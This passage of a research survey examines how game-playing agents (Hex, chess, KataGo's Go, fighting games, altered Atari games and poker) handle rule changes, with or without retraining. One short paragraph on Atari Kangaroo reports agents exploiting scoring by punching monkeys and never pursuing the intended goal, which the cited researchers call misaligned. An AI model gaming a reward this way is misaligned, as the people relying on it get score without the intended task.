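Neither explanation covers every result in their tables. After fine-tuning, the 13×13 Diagonal Hex network lost every game of 13×13 Hex in both training runs. Yet the 7×7 Diagonal Hex network, which had learned the same rule about links, won over 99% of its games on that Hex board in both runs. The 13×13 network was poor at its own game, and networks from smaller boards beat it at that game every time. Its weights seem to have been a worse starting point than random ones, perhaps because the network had lost some of its ability to learn, though nobody appears to have checked this.

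A single bad result is weak evidence, though, because results can vary widely between runs. The 11×11 Diagonal Hex network won 6% of its games at 11×11 Hex in one run and 42% in the other, although the two games use networks of equal size and nothing else had changed.

In the tests between variants, the researchers also replaced the last layers before the policy and value outputs with random weights, so that fine-tuning would begin with less biased play. This made little difference overall, although it raised the Misère network from 22% to 84% on the 19×19 Hex board. The 19×19 Diagonal Hex network rose only from 0% to 6.5% on the 11×11 board. Where the change did not help, the harmful weights were probably further back in the network.

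The networks were all tested after 20 hours of fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether a weak network was learning slowly or had been lastingly damaged. A network that won 0% of its games might have caught up with another day of training. The results also do not show how soon the successful networks caught up, and therefore how much training the transfer saved.

### Chess, and programs meant for any game

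Rigaux and Kashima tried a different way to avoid the fixed output layer. Their network, AlphaGateau, treats the squares of a chessboard as points in a graph and the possible moves as lines between them. It scores each line, so the number of outputs equals the number of possible moves, which is 1,858 on the normal board and 455 on a 5×5 one.

This network trained on 5×5 chess for a little over two days. On the full board, which it had never seen, its Elo rating was 807, on a scale where the study's networks averaged 1000. Fine-tuning raised its rating to 1181 after a couple of rounds and to 1876 after 100 rounds, which took more than five days. In one early game on the full board, it seemed to undervalue a knight, probably because knights have less room to be useful on a 5×5 board.

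The quick jump shows that something carried over from the small board, but training there first may not have saved any time. A network with half as many layers, trained only on normal chess, reached a similar level in about as many rounds. Rigaux and Kashima did not train the larger network from scratch on the full board, which would have been the proper comparison, and they trained each network only once.

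In 2025, Mészáros and colleagues tested their searchless chess network on the variant Horde without fine-tuning it. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a conventional program. On Lichess, it was better than 48.5% of players at standard chess but only 8.4% at Horde. The Hex networks also did badly when the goal changed, and this network was not retrained for the new goal.

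General game playing, in which programs must play any game from a description of its rules, is the field that would gain most from reusable networks. Plaat notes that these programs generally give up some playing strength for this generality. *Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing* (2021) explains that many of them still use tree search without a trained network because the search can start at once, while training by AlphaZero's method takes hours for each game. It proposes transfer from similar games as a remedy. In *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, a later version of their study, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) argue that a program could use information in the written rules to adapt without training.

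Work from 2026 has made little difference to transfer between games. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) applies the method to an old Nordic board game whose pieces move like rooks. It reuses AlphaZero's move encoding but trains its network on Tablut. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still treats mastering one game and transferring to another as separate achievements.

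### Whether each game needs a fresh start

Tests by Soemers and colleagues suggest that training from scratch is usually unnecessary for a close variant. Starting from the old weights worked at least as well as starting from random ones in about nine tests out of ten, even where the old network had lost every game before fine-tuning. DeepMind could probably have started most of its nine chess variants from the classical chess network, since they keep the board and the pieces. However, the networks Soemers and colleagues tested were trained with thousands of times less compute than AlphaZero and were often far from mastering their games. A stronger network might transfer more useful knowledge, or it might need more retraining to undo what it learned from the old game.

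The tests do not support skipping the retraining. Except in moves to a larger board, where the opponent was often undertrained, a transferred network almost never matched one trained on the new game. Its old experience was mostly useful as a starting point for more training, and the transfer still required a simulator, a matching of channels between the two games and another 20 hours of self-play.

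## KataGo and fighting-game agents: training on many rule sets at once

A designer can vary the rules during the original training and give the network an input that indicates which ones apply, instead of retraining it after each rule change. The best-documented example is KataGo, an open-source Go program. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) used a faster version of AlphaZero's method to train a single network to play on many board sizes and under several versions of the rules.

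### The rules KataGo practises

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19×19. A group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty point next to it. At the end, each player's score is the number of points they occupy or surround, and White gets komi, typically 7.5 extra points, for moving second.

Go rule sets differ in how they prevent endless repetition, which can arise when a player answers a capture with a recapture that restores the previous position. Positional superko bans any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones, while situational superko bans such a move only if the same player would be next to move as before. Some rule sets also allow suicide, a move that removes the player's own stones.

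Wu's main training run, in May and June 2019, took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. The program chose the rules for each game at random.

| What varied | Values | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | positional or situational superko | half each |
| Suicide | allowed or banned | half each |
| Board size | 19×19 | 37.5%, rising to 50% after two days |
| Board size | 9×9 to 18×18 | the rest, with larger boards more common |
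| Komi | 4 to 10, mostly near 7 | 95% |
| Komi | a much wider spread around 7 | 5% |
| Handicap | up to three free moves for Black | 5% |

The smallest board, 9×9, got the fewest games. After the first two days it accounted for just under 1% of them, but that was still about 40,000 games over the whole run.

KataGo's g170 run, from December 2019 to June 2020, added support for Japanese rules and included boards as small as 7×7. In the earlier 2019 run, Wu had centred komi on 7 by hand. Posting on a Go forum as lightvector, Wu wrote that in a later run people no longer favoured any komi value, and the network learned which komi was fair on each board.

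### How a rule reaches the network

The network in the 2019 paper receives 18 grids, which describe the stones and recent moves, and ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. Two of the ten encode the repetition rule, a third is 1 if suicide is legal and 0 if not, and a fourth is komi divided by 15. A fifth depends on whether komi and the board size are odd or even, and the other five record recent passes.

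The first layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the result to its output at every point *x* of the board:

*hₖ*(*x*) = *bₖ*(*x*) + Σⱼ *uₖⱼ* *gⱼ*

Here *bₖ*(*x*) is what the layer's *k*-th filter computes from the stones around *x*, *gⱼ* is the *j*-th of the ten numbers, and *uₖⱼ* is its weight.

Suppose a filter produces 0.4 near a certain shape of stones, and its weight for the suicide input is −0.6. If suicide is illegal, the input is 0 and the output remains 0.4. If suicide is legal, the input is 1 and the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which the next step changes to 0 (ignoring a rescaling step). The rest of the network therefore receives different values for the same stones and can evaluate the position differently under each rule. Without the suicide input, the network would be trained on conflicting results for identical positions and could only learn an average.

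The input also has to vary during training. If no game had allowed suicide, that input would always have been 0 and, as in the surgery example, training would not have given its weight a useful value. Setting the input to 1 later would not have helped the network handle suicide. The 2019 encoding could also represent simple ko, which bans only the immediate recapture, but the training games used only the two kinds of superko. The network could therefore take a simple-ko game as input, but it had not been trained on any.

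Generalising across komi values is easier, because KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point and what the final score will be. If Black is 8 points ahead on the board, Black wins by half a point with a komi of 7.5 and loses by 1.5 with a komi of 9.5. The network's estimate of the territory can stay the same while the score needed to win changes. The best move may still change, since a player who is now behind has to take risks.

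KataGo handles different board sizes mainly through its design, which uses convolution and global pooling much as the transferable networks of Soemers and colleagues do. Training mixes boards of all sizes. The software places each smaller board inside a larger grid and resets the unused part to zero after every operation that could change it, so the result is the same as on a grid of the right size. The pooling passes on each signal's average, and also that average multiplied by (*b* − 14)/10, where *b* is the width of the board, so that the network can learn to adjust its judgements to the board size.

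### What the breadth costs

Even excluding the rare extreme values of komi, the 2019 run covered 2 × 2 × 11 × 13 = 572 combinations of repetition rule, suicide rule, board size and komi. Nearly all of Go is the same in every combination, so most of what the network learns from one game helps with the others. Learning each combination separately would have taken far too much computation.

In the first draft of the paper, from February 2019, Wu found that mixing board sizes slightly sped up early learning but reduced the network's final strength on the 19×19 board. According to KataGo's documentation, learning with mixed sizes is also at least as fast as training on 19×19 alone, up to the level of human professionals. Small boards probably help at first because their games are short and give quick feedback on tactics that work on any board. Once the network knows these tactics, games on small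 boards take time away from learning the finer points of the large one. The draft also describes raising the share of 19×19 games to two thirds late in training.

In the current version of the paper, Wu writes that varying the games in these ways "very likely" had only a limited effect on efficiency and strength. Wu measured how much several other techniques helped by doing shorter training runs without them, but reports no such run with fixed rules and a fixed board, so it is uncertain how much the variety reduced efficiency or strength.

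KataGo trained on many rule sets and still beat a strong specialist, ELF OpenGo, a Go program from Facebook that follows AlphaZero's method. On a 19×19 board with a komi of 7.5, KataGo won between 239 and 254 games out of 400 in each of three matches. By Wu's rough estimate, it had used about a fiftieth as much self-play computation. Other improvements account for much of that efficiency. For example, without the predictions of ownership and score, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same level.

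In May 2020 KataGo also topped the 9×9 ladder of a public server for Go programs, using the same networks it used on 19×19. Many of its opponents had trained specifically for 9×9. Against the strongest few, it won close to half its games, lost only one and drew the rest.

Specialised training could still improve on this. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which lists networks from outside the main run, includes one from October 2023 that somebody fine-tuned for a few months on only 9×9 positions, many of which the main networks had badly misjudged. It is probably among the strongest KataGo networks on that board, newer ones included, but it can no longer judge other sizes accurately. The main network gives up some strength on 9×9 for the ability to play other sizes, and it keeps that ability only by continuing to train on them.

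### Larger boards than in training

KataGo's network accepts a board of any size, so anyone can test it beyond the sizes it trained on, though how well it plays depends on how far beyond them the board is. One network from December 2020 trained only on boards up to 15×15, many of them far from square. The project expects it to be weak on 19×19 boards by the standards of Go programs, but possibly still very strong by the standards of human amateurs.

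Accounts of how well KataGo's main networks play on very large boards conflict. According to KataGo's documentation, the networks from the 2020 run played "at a high level" on boards in the 20s and 30s, despite having trained on nothing larger than 19×19. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), which collects the project's release notes, includes a warning from April 2025 that the default networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" well above 25×25. Newer networks may extrapolate worse than older ones, or the first claim may have been overstated. Bad play on a 35×35 board is hard to recognise without a stronger player to compare it with.

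In May 2025, a contributor called Friday9i released such a player, a network fine-tuned for months from the official ones to play on large boards. According to the KataGo project, it should be stronger than the official networks by many hundreds of Elo points on boards in the high 20s and win virtually every game on boards in the 30s. It may still fail to finish the last details of a game on boards in the high 30s and 40s.

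The formula for board size may explain some of the trouble. In the 2019 design, the multiplier (*b* − 14)/10 ranges from −0.5 on a 9×9 board to 0.5 on a 19×19 board, but reaches 2.1 on a 35×35 board. The value estimate also uses a quadratic version, because the possible score grows with the area of the board:

((*b* − 14)² − 10) / 100

This value is 0.15 on a 19×19 board and 4.31 on a 35×35 board, about 29 times as large. The network learned its weights for much smaller values. The program also tended to crash on big boards because the policy produced infinite or undefined values. In June 2025, the developers' best guess was that signals inside the network sometimes grew extremely large, and they rescaled the weights to leave more room. They did not trace the problem to the formula, and newer networks may use a different one.

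### Rules that nobody had encoded

Adding a new rule set to KataGo took more work than adding a board size. Under Japanese rules, players score the empty points they surround but not the points their own stones occupy, so they lose points by filling in their own territory. When the game ends, human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them without playing on. A self-play program needs an exact procedure for deciding which stones are dead in every case.

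Wu therefore had to invent a playable version of the Japanese rules. KataGo's rules page describes two extra phases after the main game. The first changes the rules on repetition, and the second also gives players one point for each move, so that they can capture dead stones without losing points for filling in their territory. The procedure reproduces most official Japanese rulings, but a few rare positions score differently.

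The g170 run then started from scratch. According to the release notes for KataGo version 1.3, people with their own training runs could not continue them in the new software, because the training targets and data format had changed. They could, however, use an old network to play games in the new version and train a fresh network on those games. Many changes besides the new rules led to the restart. The new run overtook the 19-day run from 2019 within 12 to 14 days on the same number of GPUs, because the training method had improved. A few unusual positions under Japanese rules might still confuse the network, according to the notes.

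At the start of 2021, Wu made a small correction that was more like a patch. KataGo's procedure for one type of position, called double ko death, did not match the Japanese rules, so he changed it. According to the rules page, networks trained under the old version may misjudge such positions even in the new software, so users have to update both. Wu did not have to restart training again. The public run, which had begun a few weeks earlier, continued, and later networks could learn the corrected rule from new games.

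Wu expects some other rule changes to need no retraining. For example, many Chinese tournaments ban a particular repeating sequence of captures that KataGo's rules already make pointless. He thinks a network trained under simple ko would work fine with this ban, since it affects almost nothing a sensible player would do, but he does not report testing this.

Kill-all Go changes the aim of the game. Black starts with a large number of stones, such as 17 to 20, and has to keep White from making a living group anywhere on the board. A contributor called hzyhhzy adapted KataGo to this game in October 2024 by fine-tuning a network and modifying the program. The modified program encodes komi differently, so a user who runs the network in the ordinary program should set komi to 20, where the two encodings agree, instead of a value near 360. A user who sets the wrong komi would get bad advice without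 any error message.

The same developer has used KataGo's code for games other than Go, training a new network for each. In *Recent Releases of katagomo*, hzyhhzy says they decided not to enter a tournament for Gomoku, the five-in-a-row game, because entrants could not submit different engines for different rules. A network built with KataGo's code can cover many rule sets only if someone encodes the differences between them and trains the network on them together.

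The main project still trains one network for many rules and board sizes. Its public run began in November 2020, continuing from the end of the g170 run. By April 2026, KataGo's website counted 93.4 million training games from 1,385 contributors, about 22 times as many games as in the 2019 run. The May 2026 release includes optional builds for boards up to 50×50 and recommends separate networks for 9×9 and for anything above 19×19. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since moved to transformers, the network design behind large language models, and that they make its analysis significantly stronger. Even with better networks, KataGo still needs special training for board sizes at the edges of its range.

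### Games that keep adding characters

Go has had roughly the same rules for centuries, so Wu could list the variants before he started training. Fighting games are harder to plan for because their publishers keep adding characters. Each character has its own attacks, speed and reach, and an agent has to know how to play as and against it.

A designer can give each character its own network. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did this for the six most popular competitive characters in a Nintendo fighting game, and the six networks trained against one another for several days. It also measured how quickly a network trained on one character could learn to play another. Transfer was especially fast between Fox and Falco, which are near-copies of each other. Some skills, such as staying on the stage and dodging, are useful for every character.

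Fine-tuning an existing network for each new opponent takes less training. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) trained agents for 10 million steps to fight Ryu, a character from the Street Fighter series. In one test, it then fine-tuned a single network against other characters in turn, from easiest to hardest, for 2 million steps each. That is a fifth of the original training per opponent, but the total grows with the number of opponents, and 300 would take 600 million steps.

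*Breaking the mold* (2024) describes Naruto Mobile as a one-on-one game with over 300 characters and 60-second matches, in which each player also chooses a scroll and a pet with their own abilities. The characters alone make about 90,000 pairings of a player's character with an opponent's. Practising every pairing thoroughly would be impractical, and each new character would add 600 or more.

*Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (2024) describes Shūkai, an agent that serves as a practice partner for players of Naruto Mobile. Its designers trained it on only 13% of the characters, or about 40 if the roster was around 300, and they report that it was consistently competent with every character in the game. To help it generalise, they quantified the state of the fight, among other measures.

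An agent can handle a new character much more easily if its network receives the character's statistics as numbers, as OpenAI Five's did, because the new character is then largely a new combination of familiar quantities. A label such as "character 301" gives the network no information about a character it has not trained on. Similarly, KataGo can play with an unusual komi because it receives komi as a number.

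The choice of training characters also matters. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) tested this in a mobile game similar to Dota 2. Each model trained with one hero and then, without further training, faced other opponents or controlled other heroes. Models trained on two of the heroes, Luna and Buzhihuowu, did better than the others against four unfamiliar opponents. A varied sample of characters should therefore prepare an agent better than one chosen at random or for convenience, although the experiment does not show how to choose a varied sample.

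Shūkai's result is encouraging for updates, but the other 87% of the characters are an easier test than next year's releases because they already existed when the designers chose what the agent would observe. A future character could have a kind of ability that those observations leave out, and then even a well-trained network would lack the information it needed. Shūkai also had to meet a lower standard than OpenAI Five, since a practice partner must be consistently competent but does not have to beat world champions.

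DeepMind mostly avoided this problem with AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. The game has three races, or playable factions, with different units and buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a separate agent for each race, and all three reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players. Each agent had to learn to play only one race against all three. This approach requires three networks for StarCraft II's fixed roster, but would require over 300 for Naruto Mobile.

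StarCraft II also changes through new maps and balance patches, and training a separate agent for each race does not prepare the agents for those changes. An early version of AlphaStar, demonstrated by DeepMind in January 2019, played only one race on a single map. Later agents played on the same maps as human players on the public ladder. DeepMind does not appear to have published a test of how well these agents would play after later patches, or how much training they would need to catch up.

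### Which changes training can anticipate

Designers can vary a rule during training only if they can describe it to the network and simulate games that use it. Komi, board size and the suicide rule easily meet both conditions. Japanese scoring met them only after Wu turned it into an exact procedure. OpenAI could randomise heroes' starting armour and speed, but could not include an item that Valve had not yet announced.

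A game's publisher has an advantage over an outside laboratory because it knows what the next patch will change. It could add the new version to the training games weeks before release. The agent would then be ready on release day, even though it could not have adapted to the patch without that training.

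## Altered Atari games and poker: trained agents left as they are

KataGo can play under several rule sets because it trained on them, but most agents train on one game that never changes. If the game is then altered and the agent is not retrained, its performance varies widely. OpenAI Five's old policy played new versions of Dota 2 well enough to keep learning, while networks moved between board games usually lost almost every match before retraining.

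The broadest test of agents without retraining uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered these games, mostly to make them easier. Agents trained on the originals usually scored far lower on the altered versions, whereas most people scored higher.

### Editing a game while it runs

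The games' source code is not public, so researchers cannot rewrite a rule directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes software that changes numbers in the console's working memory during play. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, and giving these all the same value makes the cars drive side by side.

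Some changes take more work. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, the "lazy enemy" change makes the computer's paddle stand still until the agent returns the ball. Two memory cells hold the height of the computer's paddle, but the game overwrites any change to one of them at the next step, so only editing the other has an effect. The software checks which way the ball is moving and, while it travels towards the agent, keeps writing the paddle's old height back into memory.

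By 2025 the collection had more than 220 variations. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that see only the screen. Four of them (DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN) choose actions by their estimated reward. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, learn a policy. PPO is the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, and IMPALA was designed to learn from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and received no training on the variations.

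### Measuring the drop

Atari scores run from single digits to hundreds of thousands, so Blüml and colleagues report a relative change. Let *M* be the agent's average score and *R* the score of a player that presses buttons at random:

change = [(*M*_altered − *R*_altered) − (*M*_original − *R*_original)] / |*M*_original − *R*_original|

In Pong, the score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. DQN scored 19 in the original game and −15 against the lazy enemy, while random play scored −20.6 in both. DQN's margin over random play therefore fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86%, where −100% would mean the agent was no better than random.

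To average across games, they also divide each agent's margin over random play by an expert human's margin on the original game. IMPALA's average on the variations stayed above the expert's level. But IMPALA lost more than half its margin on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played, and the other agents generally lost more.

The table gives average scores on the original and altered versions of eight of those games.

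| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | cars do not move | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing | player is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
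| Space Invaders | shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Asterix | player is Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |

Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary change would hurt an agent. Some of the other variations did no harm. PPO scored slightly higher in Breakout when all the bricks were red, and DQN's score in the shooting game StarGunner nearly quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still.

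### Two games in detail

The computer's paddle in Pong follows a fixed rule, moving up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work that both papers cite found that agents learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's. Researchers often inspect a network by highlighting the parts of the image that most affect its choice. In Pong, this method highlights the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be following the ball.

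The lazy enemy removes this cue but leaves the ball visible. Five of the six agents then lost heavily, although the opponent was no better at the game. Delfosse and colleagues also trained a new PPO agent against the lazy enemy from the start, and it scored 18.1. The PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game but −12.6 against the lazy enemy. The altered game is evidently no harder to learn, so the old agent's failure must come from what it had learned.

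In Freeway, the player scores a point each time the chicken crosses the road, and a car that hits the chicken knocks it back. When the cars were stopped, people made twice as many crossings as they did in normal traffic, while DQN, C51 and i-DQN made none. These agents may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which a stopped car never does, but Blüml and colleagues do not establish the cause.

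The result also depends on where the cars stop. In another version, which seems to park them at the edge of the screen, PPO made 39 crossings and MDQN made 40, more than either made in normal traffic. IMPALA, which had done best when the cars stopped elsewhere, made only 11. An agent can pass one test with stopped cars and fail another that looks equivalent to a person.

### How the people were tested

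Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and avoided professional gamers. They analysed 128 of the 160 people who finished, leaving out those who had stopped playing properly or had technical trouble. (Another passage of the paper gives 134.) Each person played only one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes playing it for a score and another 15 playing the altered version. A bonus of up to £3 depended on their scores.

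The average rose in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where every agent also did worse in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, or had learned a safe route that no longer existed.

The study probably overstates how well people adapt. Everyone played the altered version last, after nearly half an hour on the original, and beginners improve a lot in that time. A second group that kept playing the original would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. The instructions for Freeway also told people that the cars had stopped, which the agents had to do without.

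The human players also started from a low level. In Pong their average rose by only three points, which counts as a 55% gain under the formula. Even after losing 86% of its margin, DQN played about as well against the lazy enemy as people had played ordinary Pong. The trained agents lost most of a skill that these people never had, so the percentages show how well each kept its own level, not who played better.

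### When the scoring changes too

In Asterix, the player collects objects and avoids lyres. Replacing Asterix with Obelix raised the average human score fifteenfold, from about 1,358 to 20,384. The score from random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063, so the objects were evidently worth more points.

The formula subtracts the random score from each average. That leaves people with a margin of 1,139 on the original and 18,322 on the variation, a gain of about 1,500%. Subtraction would be the right correction if the new version simply gave everyone a fixed bonus. It does not remove a change of scale. Suppose that every object is worth *k* times as much and that everyone plays exactly as before. Both *M* and *R* then grow by the factor *k*, and the formula gives

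[*k*(*M* − *R*) − (*M* − *R*)] / (*M* − *R*) = *k* − 1

Random play scored about 9.4 times as much in the new version. If the scoring scale changed by that factor, a player that did not adapt at all would appear to gain 840%.

Dividing each score by the random-play score roughly adjusts for the change in the objects' value. People scored 6.2 times as much as random play on the original and 9.9 times as much on the variation, so by this measure they improved by about 60%. DQN fell from 47 times the random score to less than twice the random score. C51 rose slightly, from about 36 times to 40, and IMPALA rose from 16 times to 116, a much larger gain than people made. These multiples are only approximate, because the variation may change more than the objects' value.

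### Shortcuts

Blüml and colleagues attribute most of the drops to shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right action in the original game but aren't the reason it is right. The opponent's paddle in Pong is one example. Training rewards whatever works, so it doesn't favor following the ball over following the paddle as long as both lead to the same action.

Colour seems to be another such cue. All six agents scored between 77 and 99 in Boxing, but between −7 and −1 when their own boxer was red. Another agent, which received only the outlines of objects without colour, scored 96 both times. The agents that received the full picture had apparently relied on how the boxer looked. However, standard preprocessing shrinks the picture and turns it grey before the agent receives it. A red boxer that is obvious to a person may be hard to make out in that version, in which case part of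 the drop comes from the agents' difficulty in detecting the boxer.

Removing colour did not help when the gameplay changed. The agent that received outlines scored 8,425 in ordinary Kangaroo and 0 without the monkeys. Agents that received a list of objects and chose their actions with decision trees did better, and their losses stayed below 30% in 9 of the 15 games. The form of an agent's input and policy therefore affects how much of its learning it can reuse.

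Agents fail in Kangaroo for a different reason. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys brings 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the game's manual. The agents had become good at fighting monkeys but had never learned to reach the joey, so they failed when the monkeys were removed. Blüml and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour, but the scoring is as much at fault as the agents.

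The cause is less clear in other games. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, a change players often don't notice, cut DQN's score by almost 90%. DQN might have been using the shields to aim, or repeating a sequence of moves that no longer worked. A drop in score shows that something the agent relied on has changed, but finding out what takes a further experiment like the one in Pong.

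### How far this applies to self-play agents

None of the Atari agents learned by self-play. The opponent in Pong is the same program in every game, so its paddle is a dependable cue. A self-play agent's opponent changes during training, so a trick that depends on one opponent's habits should be less reliable. The agent could still rely on a habit that all its past copies share.

The agents also saw almost no variety in training. The main source of randomness was that the game sometimes ignored a new action and repeated the last one. OpenAI Five trained with varied hero statistics and gradually introduced rules, and KataGo trains on hundreds of rule combinations, which pushed both to learn things that hold in more than one version. The Atari results are therefore better evidence about agents trained without such variety than about how OpenAI Five would handle a patch.

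### Would a little retraining fix it?

Blüml and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their results don't show how quickly an agent could recover. A very low first score is a poor guide to recovery, since a Hex network that at first lost every game of Misère Hex won 98% of its games after more training.

Delfosse and colleagues come closer, though they trained new agents on the variations instead of fine-tuning old ones. After 10 million frames of training, a new PPO agent scored 2,228 in an altered Ms. Pac-Man maze, about as much as PPO scored in the original maze. The old agent had scored 456 in the altered maze. In a version of Boxing where the player can use only one arm, the old agent scored 1.9 and the new one 82.2. New agents trained the same way scored 0 in Kangaroo without dangers and Donkey Kong without barrels.

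These two games are easier for a person but harder for an agent to learn. With no monkeys to punch, the kangaroo earns nothing until it has climbed a long way, and an agent that starts by moving at random may never get that far. Fine-tuning would probably have the same problem, because an old agent that never earns a point has no reward to learn from. When Delfosse and colleagues started the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, agents did learn to reach it.

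They also tried one form of further training, in Freeway. A C51 agent that trained only in normal traffic, without a standard technique that repeats each action for several frames, failed to learn the game. Another, which trained for 7 million steps with stationary cars and then 3 million in normal traffic, learned to reach the far side and avoid the cars. What it learned in the easy game clearly carried over, but it went from an easy version to a hard one, the reverse of the main test, and nearly a third of its training came after the change.

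### Taking actions away from poker players

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) tested self-play agents, mostly in small versions of poker. Leduc poker has six cards, three actions and two rounds of betting. Kujur also built larger versions, with up to 40 cards and 5,531 situations in which the player might have to decide. After the agents had learned the normal game, an adversary program began removing legal actions from one of the two players, the victim. It could remove one action in each situation, as long as at least one remained.

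The adversary could see the victim's private card, and it learned by trial and error which removals made the victim lose the most. It adjusted its choices after every 500 hands of further self-play. In the largest game, a DQN victim lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the adversary chose them. Part of that gap could have come from the adversary removing more actions, so in ordinary Leduc, Kujur made random removal affect exactly as many situations, about 65. The victim then lost 1.03 per hand, compared with 2.32 under the adversary.

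The choice of situation matters because decisions differ in how often they come up and how much depends on them. Kujur estimates the damage as

loss ≈ Σ *ρ*(*h*) × [*Q*(*h*, best action) − *Q*(*h*, action left to the victim)]

Here *ρ*(*h*) is the chance of reaching situation *h*, and *Q* is the expected result of an action there. If a decision comes up in 20% of hands and the remaining action is worth 1.5 less than the best one, removing the best action lowers the expected result by about 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 per hand. An adversary that targets the largest of these products does far more harm than random removal. The sum is an approximation, because removing an action in one situation changes how often other situations arise.

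The victims did not recover with more practice. In a ten-card version of Leduc, one was losing about 1.9 per hand by the end of the adversary's training. Kujur then fixed the removals and let the agents play 15,000 more hands. The victim's average moved between −1.2 and −2.1 with no upward trend.

Kujur calls this a failure to adapt, but another result suggests that there may have been little left to recover. Using an agent that learns a table of values for ordinary Leduc, Kujur compared different amounts of training under the removals:

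| Training under the removals | Average result per hand |
|---|---|
| No removals at all | +0.05 |
| None: the trained agent faces them unprepared | −0.58 |
| Continued training from the old agent | −2.65 |
| New training from scratch | −2.71 |

An agent trained from scratch in the reduced game did no better than one that had first learned the normal game, so the victim's earlier training was not holding it back. The reduced game itself probably puts the victim at a disadvantage. More training made the victim's results worse, most likely because its opponent was also training and learned to exploit the missing actions. A program that solves the reduced game exactly could show how much of the loss was avoidable. Kuhn poker, the smallest game, doesn't need this calculation because each decision has only two actions, so an adversary that removes one everywhere leaves the victim nothing to choose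 or learn.

Unlike Kujur's adversary, a publisher's patch normally changes the game for both sides, and its designers usually want the game to stay balanced. They don't search for the change that would hurt one player most, or remove an action only when a player holds a particular card. When the adversary could not see the private card, the victim lost 1.71 per hand instead of 2.30, but this was still more than it lost under random removal.

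In the study's closest equivalent to an ordinary rule change, Kujur permanently removed one player's ability to move up in two games without cards. In the first, the player must reach a goal on a small grid before a predator intercepts it. After training without the move, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 before, because it found other routes. In the second, two players compete to collect resources, and losing the move raised the restricted player's average result by 0.32.

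## Learning an unfamiliar game without retraining

The Atari agents that Blüml and colleagues tested could not improve at an altered game with practice, because their weights were fixed and they kept no memory between games. A network with fixed weights can still improve if its input includes a record of earlier attempts, because its actions depend on its input as well as its weights.

### AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained to learn unfamiliar games without retraining. AdA moves around a simulated 3D world, which it sees in first person. Each task combines a layout, a goal and some rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a rule might replace both with a purple cube and a new black cube. When the software hides some or all of the rules, AdA has to discover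 them by experiment.

AdA attempts each task several times, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory. During training, AdA had between one and six trials at a task before its memory was cleared for the next task.

A simple example shows why such training produces an agent that can learn. Suppose each task has six trials, and the agent has to combine object A with B in half of the tasks and with C in the other half. A wrong choice ends the trial without reward. An agent that always chooses B succeeds in an average of 3 trials per task. An agent that switches to C when B fails succeeds in all six trials in half of the tasks and in five trials in the rest, for an average of 5.5. Switching earns more reward, so training pushes the weights towards it. The trained weights hold a procedure for finding the answer, which also works on tasks the agent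 has never encountered.

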